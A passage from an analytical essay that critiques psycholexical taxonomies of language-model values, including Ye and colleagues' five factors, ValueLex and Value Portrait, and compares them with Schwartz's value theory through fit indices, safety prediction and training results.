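Honesty and avoiding harm are poor test cases, because developers have trained for both for years. Human agency is a better one. Researchers would need to compare OpenAI's models with others from the same period, since the whole industry may be moving in the same direction:

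effect = (change in OpenAI's models) − (change in other companies' models)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of answers expressing human agency rises from 12 to 30 per cent in OpenAI's models and from 11 to 15 per cent in other companies' models. The effect is 18 − 4 = 14 percentage points. A real study would also have to account for everything else that OpenAI changed between the two sets of models.

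Each factor needs to be considered separately. If OpenAI trained all its new models to respect human agency to the same degree, the value would hardly vary among them, but it would distinguish them from other companies' models. It could then appear as a new factor that disappears when researchers exclude OpenAI's models, which would be strong evidence for the objection. If a factor for human agency also appeared among the other companies' models, the new document couldn't be the only explanation.

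Direct questions would bias the test towards the objection, because a model that has learned the document can repeat its headings. Requests for advice would be better. Records of behaviour would be better still, such as whether an agent leaves a decision to the user when it could make it alone. Models released in the first weeks after the announcement may have done most of their training under the old version, so a null result from them would be weak evidence against the objection. The comparison also needs answers from the older models, which researchers should collect before OpenAI withdraws them.

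## Whether results can justify a taxonomy instead

Every objection so far is about where a taxonomy's words come from. Someone could accept these objections and still defend the five factors that Ye and colleagues found by pointing to their uses. If the factors fit the data, predict how safely a model behaves and help developers train a better one, the source of the words may not matter much.

### The dispute over human value words

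Psychologists have already argued about this for human values, although the machine studies can give a different impression. Schwartz's theory doesn't rely on the lexical hypothesis, but some other research on human values does, contrary to a remark by Biedma and colleagues. Chen and Ye list personal values among the subjects that psychologists have studied through word lists over the past century, and Ye and colleagues cite lexical studies of Estonian and Romanian values.

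In 2016, Boele De Raad and colleagues compared the value vocabularies of the Netherlands, Austria and Spain. They wanted to find a structure that the three countries share while keeping the values peculiar to each. An analysis of 139 shared terms gave five components: self-direction, virtue, pleasure, spirituality, and pride and reputation. A larger analysis also gave five, but pleasure and virtue were no longer distinct components.

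Schwartz (2017), in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures*, largely dismissed the case for starting from words. De Raad's group had argued that Schwartz's list gave too much space to security and too little to aesthetics. Schwartz replied that their list had surprisingly little security. None of their components or facets had security in its name, and the only word that referred to it directly was the 43rd item under "competence-self-realization". Yet people who feel even moderately threatened put security ahead of other motives.

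This is a problem for anyone who relies on the completeness of a dictionary, because a complete list of words doesn't guarantee a complete list of components. Dutch, German and Spanish all have words for security, so the researchers must have lost the value when they selected terms or summarised the ratings.

Schwartz is less convincing on aesthetics. Researchers in 20 countries could add missing values to the survey, and none added an aesthetic one, so Schwartz infers that beauty is not an important motive for many people. But what a theory covers evidently depends a good deal on the theorist. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, report that Münsterberg's model of 1908 has a place for beauty, Spranger's of 1921 includes an aesthetic type of person, and Gouveia's recent theory lists beauty as a value.

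Schwartz's main argument, though, is that his theory was meant to describe a continuous circle of values, not a list of terms. In his view, researchers can cut the circle into 4, 10 or 19 segments as they need, so any value that a lexical study turns up should have a place on it. When De Raad's group extracted seven components instead of five, six of them resembled Schwartz's power, benevolence, tradition, achievement, self-direction and stimulation. Another team found the circle in answers to an Estonian questionnaire based on a lexical study.

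This defence risks making the theory impossible to refute, since any set of items will land somewhere on a two-dimensional plot. The claim has content only if the order round the circle stays the same. Schwartz concedes that the order shifts slightly with the methods and items used, and that a sphere is probably more accurate than a circle.

Schwartz also checked the five components by ranking the three countries on each and comparing the rankings with those from earlier cross-national studies. Two of the eight comparisons matched perfectly, one for virtue and one for pleasure, and Schwartz takes this as support for those components. It is very weak support. Three countries can stand in only six orders, so any one comparison has a one-in-six chance of matching by luck. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least two matches in eight would be

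1 − (5/6)⁸ − 8 × (1/6) × (5/6)⁷ ≈ 0.40

The argument about culture applies most directly to machines. To compare countries, De Raad's group had to drop the terms that the countries didn't share, and with them most of what was distinctive about each vocabulary. Schwartz concludes that a lexical study also imposes a common set of constructs on everyone, which is what its supporters criticize theory for doing. Ye and colleagues' list shrank in much the same way, leaving only 92 values in the final five factors. Anything peculiar to one family of models could easily have disappeared.

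De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017), in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values*, replied to each of Schwartz's points, especially on how well the two approaches cover the domain of values. Ye and colleagues cite that reply when they complain that theory-driven systems depend on the theorist's subjective choices, cover too little and can't adapt to new contexts. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* recommends starting with data and then using theory to explain whatever structure emerges, because starting with a theory restricts what researchers look for and therefore what they find.

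Schwartz ended with a challenge both sides could accept, to show that components derived from words predict or explain more than the popular value systems do. Hanel and colleagues made a similar comparison, giving 271 university students questionnaires for seven value models to see which best predicted prosocial behaviour, mental health and pro-environmental behaviour. Four of the questionnaires were too unreliable to use. Of the other three, the one for Schwartz's refined theory predicted all three outcomes best. But the study didn't include De Raad's components, so it doesn't meet Schwartz's challenge.

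Contests like this also tend to favour systems with more values, because each extra score is another chance to match an outcome by luck. Schwartz's refined theory has 19 values and Gouveia's has six. Without a correction for this, 19 scores unrelated to an outcome would still explain an average of 19 ÷ 270, or 7 per cent, of its variance in a sample of 271, while six would explain about 2 per cent.

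### How well the five factors fit the data

Ye and colleagues took up a similar challenge for machines and compared their own factors with Schwartz's values in three ways. The first, confirmatory factor analysis, tests a structure in which researchers specify beforehand which values belong to which factor. A computer then finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and a statistic called χ² measures the remaining misfit. If the structure is right, χ² should be close to the degrees of freedom, *df*, which is the number of observed variances and correlations minus the number of quantities the computer estimated.

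Two common indices turn the excess misfit into something easier to read:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − *df*) ÷ (χ²₀ − *df*₀)

RMSEA = √[(χ² − *df*) ÷ (*df* × (*N* − 1))]

The zeros mark a baseline in which no two values correlate, and *N* is the number of respondents. The CFI (comparative fit index) is the share of the baseline's excess misfit that the structure removes. Researchers usually want a CFI of at least 0.90, preferably 0.95. The RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) is the misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. By convention, an RMSEA up to about 0.06 is good, 0.08 is tolerable and anything above 0.10 is poor.

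| Structure | CFI | RMSEA | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's four regions | 0.56 | 0.10 | 340 | 1,484 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 324 | 1,464 |
| Ye and colleagues' five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 | 265 | 1,145 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that their system fits better. It does on the CFI, but it has the worst RMSEA of the three. Its CFI of 0.68 is also far below the usual threshold, and all three structures fail by the method's ordinary standards.

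It is odd that the five factors come first on one index and last on the other. If all three structures had faced the same values and the same respondents, the denominators in both formulas would have been nearly equal, and the two indices should have ranked the structures in the same order. The last two columns suggest an explanation. AIC and BIC both reward fit and penalise complexity, but AIC adds 2 for each of the *k* estimated quantities, while BIC adds the natural logarithm of *N*. The difference between them therefore reveals *k*:

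BIC − AIC = *k* × (ln *N* − 2)

A structure in which each of *p* values loads on one of *m* correlated factors requires estimating 2*p* + *m*(*m* − 1) ÷ 2 quantities. With 693 respondents, that means estimating about 252 quantities for the four regions treated as factors (123 values) and 194 for the five factors (92 values).

So Schwartz's regions apparently had to account for all 123 values, while the five factors had to account only for the 92 left after Ye and colleagues removed those that blurred their pattern. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the value of *N*. If they counted only the half of the data they held out for this test, the figure for the five factors would be about 229, still below the 256 that 123 values would require. AIC and BIC can't meaningfully compare structures that describe different sets of variables.

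The way words were assigned to Schwartz's categories also put his theory at a disadvantage. Schwartz never said where "timeliness" or "evidence-based" belongs, so Ye and colleagues used an embedding model to match every word to the category closest in meaning, however poor the match. They assigned words to their own factors based on how the tested models' scores correlate, which gave their structure an obvious advantage. The CFI of 0.23 may therefore reflect the matching more than the theory.

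Holding out half the data should reduce this advantage. But each model supplied 21 respondents, and unless the researchers kept each model's respondents in the same half, most models would have had respondents in both. The test would then show that the factors fit the same models again, not new ones.

### Predicting which model is safer

Schwartz's own criterion was prediction, and here the five factors look better. Ye and colleagues gave models the prompts from SALAD-Bench, a benchmark for safety, and used their usual method to score the values in the answers. They then trained a simple classifier to say which of two models has the higher safety score on that benchmark. It gives each model a weighted sum of its value scores, *s*, and converts the difference into a probability:

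P(A is safer than B) = exp(*s*_A) ÷ (exp(*s*_A) + exp(*s*_B))

The reported weights are 0.81 for Social Responsibility, 0.78 for Rule-Following, 0.77 for Rationality, −0.74 for Risk-Taking and −0.89 for Self-Competence. Suppose model A scores 0.2 higher than model B on Social Responsibility, 0.3 higher on Rule-Following, 0.4 lower on Risk-Taking and the same on the rest. Their weighted sums then differ by 0.69, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.67 that A is the safer model.

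| Value system | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Schwartz's four regions | 81% ± 15 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 74% ± 16 |
| Five factors | 87% ± 9 |

All three systems do better than guessing, which would be right half the time, so they carry some information about safety. The differences between them are harder to trust. The five factors lead the four regions by 6 points, but the spread (apparently over repeated trials) is 15 points for one and 9 for the other. Ye and colleagues list safety scores for only 17 models. If those are the models they used, they make 136 pairs, and each model appears in 16 of them, so the pairs aren't independent. Some pairs are also nearly tied, such as an InternLM model at 95.52 and a Qwen model at 95.51.

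Schwartz's ten values did worse than his four regions, even though the regions are made up of those values and can hardly contain more information. This is probably because a classifier with ten weights and so few models to learn from fits chance patterns in the training data. The comparison therefore depends partly on the number of scores. Unlike in the student sample, having more scores is a disadvantage here because the test uses new pairs.

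The classifier's weights range only from 0.74 to 0.89 in size, so it comes close to adding three scores and subtracting the other two. A single score for something like general caution might have predicted safety just as well. To show that the five dimensions contribute separately to the prediction, researchers would have to compare them with a one-score system, and Ye and colleagues didn't do this.

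"Prediction" also overstates what this test shows, because the value scores came from answers to the same benchmark's prompts. If a model explains how to pick a stranger's lock, the benchmark labels the answer unsafe and the evaluator model labels it opposed to legality, so both labels describe the same answer. The researchers could have tested real prediction by measuring values from ordinary advice and using those scores to predict behaviour on the safety prompts.

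### Using the factors to train a model

For the third comparison, Ye and colleagues used each value system as a training target. For each system, they found the value profile that best matched people's preferred answers. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others, to move a model's answers towards that profile.

| Training target | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
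|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's values, original method | −1.52 | 2.15 |
| Schwartz's values, revised method | −1.40 | 2.13 |
| Five factors, revised method | −1.26 | 2.16 |

Ye and colleagues call a change in harmlessness from −1.52 to −1.40 an improvement, which implies that higher scores are better, although elsewhere they credit their own system with the "lowest harmlessness". On that reading, replacing Schwartz's values with the five factors raises harmlessness by 0.14 and helpfulness by 0.03. Revising the method while keeping Schwartz's values had already raised harmlessness by 0.12. They don't report the spread of any of these scores, so we can't tell whether a second training run would reverse the order.

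The targets may explain some of the difference. The profile for Schwartz's values set hedonism as high as possible and achievement at zero, the reverse of the original method. A model trained to favour pleasure could plausibly come out slightly less harmless. The profile for the five factors is also odd, because it set Self-Competence as high as possible even though that factor has the most negative weight in the safety test. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since people may prefer confident answers that are also less safe, but they make it hard to say what the factor is useful for.

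### What usefulness would say about the premise

Even if better tests confirmed all these advantages, the lexical hypothesis could still be false of models. The nineteenth-century chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements mainly by atomic weight and correctly predicted several that nobody had found. Physicists later showed that the order depends on the charge of the nucleus, so the table's success didn't show that weight was the right basis for it.

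Similarly, the five factors might predict safety because ValueLlama is good at spotting reckless advice, or because principal components of almost any long list of value words would separate careful models from careless ones. To test the premise, researchers would need to vary the source of the words and keep everything else the same. They could take 123 value words from models' text, 123 from a human dictionary and 123 from philosophers' writings, run each list through the same scoring and analysis, and compare how well the resulting factors predict the safety of models that weren't used to build them. If the factors from models' text consistently predicted safety better, that would be evidence that models' own language contains something that other sources miss. Comparing the five factors with Schwartz's values can't provide this evidence, because the two systems differ in much more than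 the source of their words.

Usefulness also can't replace the reason the lexical hypothesis originally gave for thinking that nothing important is missing. A taxonomy can do well on every task its makers thought of and still omit a value that matters for the next one. If usefulness is the only standard, different uses may call for different taxonomies. A developer who wants to predict unsafe answers and a researcher who wants to know how models differ may not end up with the same five factors.

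### Whether anyone has found the same factors twice

The lexical tradition has its own stricter test, which is whether the same dimensions recur across samples, methods and languages. The Big Five gained much of their credibility this way. De Raad's components have a weaker record, since pleasure and virtue did not recur in a second analysis by the same group. Researchers who present value taxonomies for machines as successors to the Big Five are therefore claiming credibility from trait research that lexical studies of values have not earned.

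The two machine taxonomies differ on how many dimensions there are (three in ValueLex, five for Ye and colleagues) and on whether those dimensions conflict. Yet both studies include models from the Llama 2, Tulu 2, Mistral and Baichuan families, and Ye and colleagues added the terms from ValueLex to their own list. Since the two teams reached different structures with similar models and partly the same words, the structure must depend heavily on the method.

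This disagreement doesn't refute either taxonomy, because lists of value words and scored advice may reveal different things. But then neither taxonomy can be called the value system of language models in general. Researchers could narrow down the cause without new models by scoring ValueLex's sentence completions with ValueLlama. If the five factors appeared, the disagreement would come from how each team measured values. If they didn't, the most likely cause would be the value prompts, because only Ye and colleagues used them.

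Ye and colleagues do have one kind of replication. Each model's profiles were compared across two sets of prompts, one asking for advice and the other designed to draw out unsafe answers, and the average correlation was 0.87. One model, an early Mistral, had a correlation of just 0.19, and without it the average is 0.92. But the comparison seems to cover only the five factor scores, and with five points a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The comparison also tests whether a model keeps its profile on a fixed set of factors, not whether a new analysis would find the same factors.

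They also found that models with more consistent profiles tend to be safer, with a correlation of 0.73. The choice of prompts could explain this. A model that complies with dangerous requests will look less law-abiding on the second set of prompts than on the first, so its profile will change, while a model that refuses will look responsible on both.

Neither machine taxonomy has been through the test that matters most in the lexical tradition, which is to repeat the study in another language. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is limited to English and that models' values can vary between languages. A researcher who repeated it in Korean would match the two sets of words and compare the loadings *a* and *b* on each factor with a congruence coefficient:

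*φ* = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ ÷ √(Σ*a*ᵢ² × Σ*b*ᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient, *φ*, equals 1 when two factors' loadings have the same pattern, and researchers usually require at least 0.85 to call the factors similar. If three words load at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 in English and at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2 in Korean, *φ* is 1.14 ÷ √(1.14 × 1.17) = 0.99.

Failure to replicate the taxonomy in a second language would be more informative than success, which would prove little when a single network learned both languages. If Risk-Taking failed to replicate in Korean while the models stayed the same, the cause would have to be a dependence on English words, the evaluator's poor grasp of Korean, or a real change in how models behave when they switch languages. Either of the first two would count heavily against the taxonomy, and researchers could check the second by having Korean speakers score some of the answers.

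### Taxonomies that don't need the premise

*Do LLMs Have Values?* starts from theory instead of the lexical hypothesis. It uses Schwartz's ten values because they are established and people can understand the results, and it puts 106 models in the same space as about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. The researchers queried each model 150,000 times across 625 scenarios so that they could represent it as a distribution of answers instead of a single point. They then measured how far apart two distributions are, counting both the distance between their averages and the difference in their shapes.

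The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from their closest country. Differences in averages accounted for about 92 per cent of the gap, measured in squared distance. The answers of 11 of 21 representative models also varied less than those of the least varied national group.

The comparison with people justifies using Schwartz's values here, but it doesn't show that ten human values are the right way to divide up models' values. Some of the distance between people and models may come from the questions, since people answered a standard survey and models answered scenarios the researchers designed.

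Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, keep Schwartz's categories but use people's responses to link texts to values. They collected questions and answers from real conversations with chatbots, from Reddit and from the advice column Dear Abby. People rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the same people's scores on each value. If people who care about security tend to agree with an answer, it becomes an item for measuring security, whether or not it contains a word for security.

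Some older benchmarks did poorly under the same procedure. Only 5 per cent of items sampled from ValueNet and 10 per cent from FULCRA matched the values on their original labels. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since a person's opinion of one short text is a weak sign of their values. Still, the result is a reason for caution about every method that infers a value from what a text seems to mean, including ValueLlama. It also affects the training comparison, because FULCRA comes from the same paper as the alignment method that Ye and colleagues adapted.

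When *Value Portrait* applied its items to 44 models, the models favoured benevolence, security and self-direction and gave less weight to tradition, power and achievement. This is the only one of these approaches that uses evidence about people's values, rather than the meaning of words, to decide what an item measures. Its weakness is that the evidence comes from people. Those who agree with "talk to your parents before you decide" may do so because they value tradition, while a model may give the same advice because its training rewarded caution. *Value Portrait* would need to show that answers that correlate in people also correlate in models, which would require a large sample of models, as a psycholexical study does.
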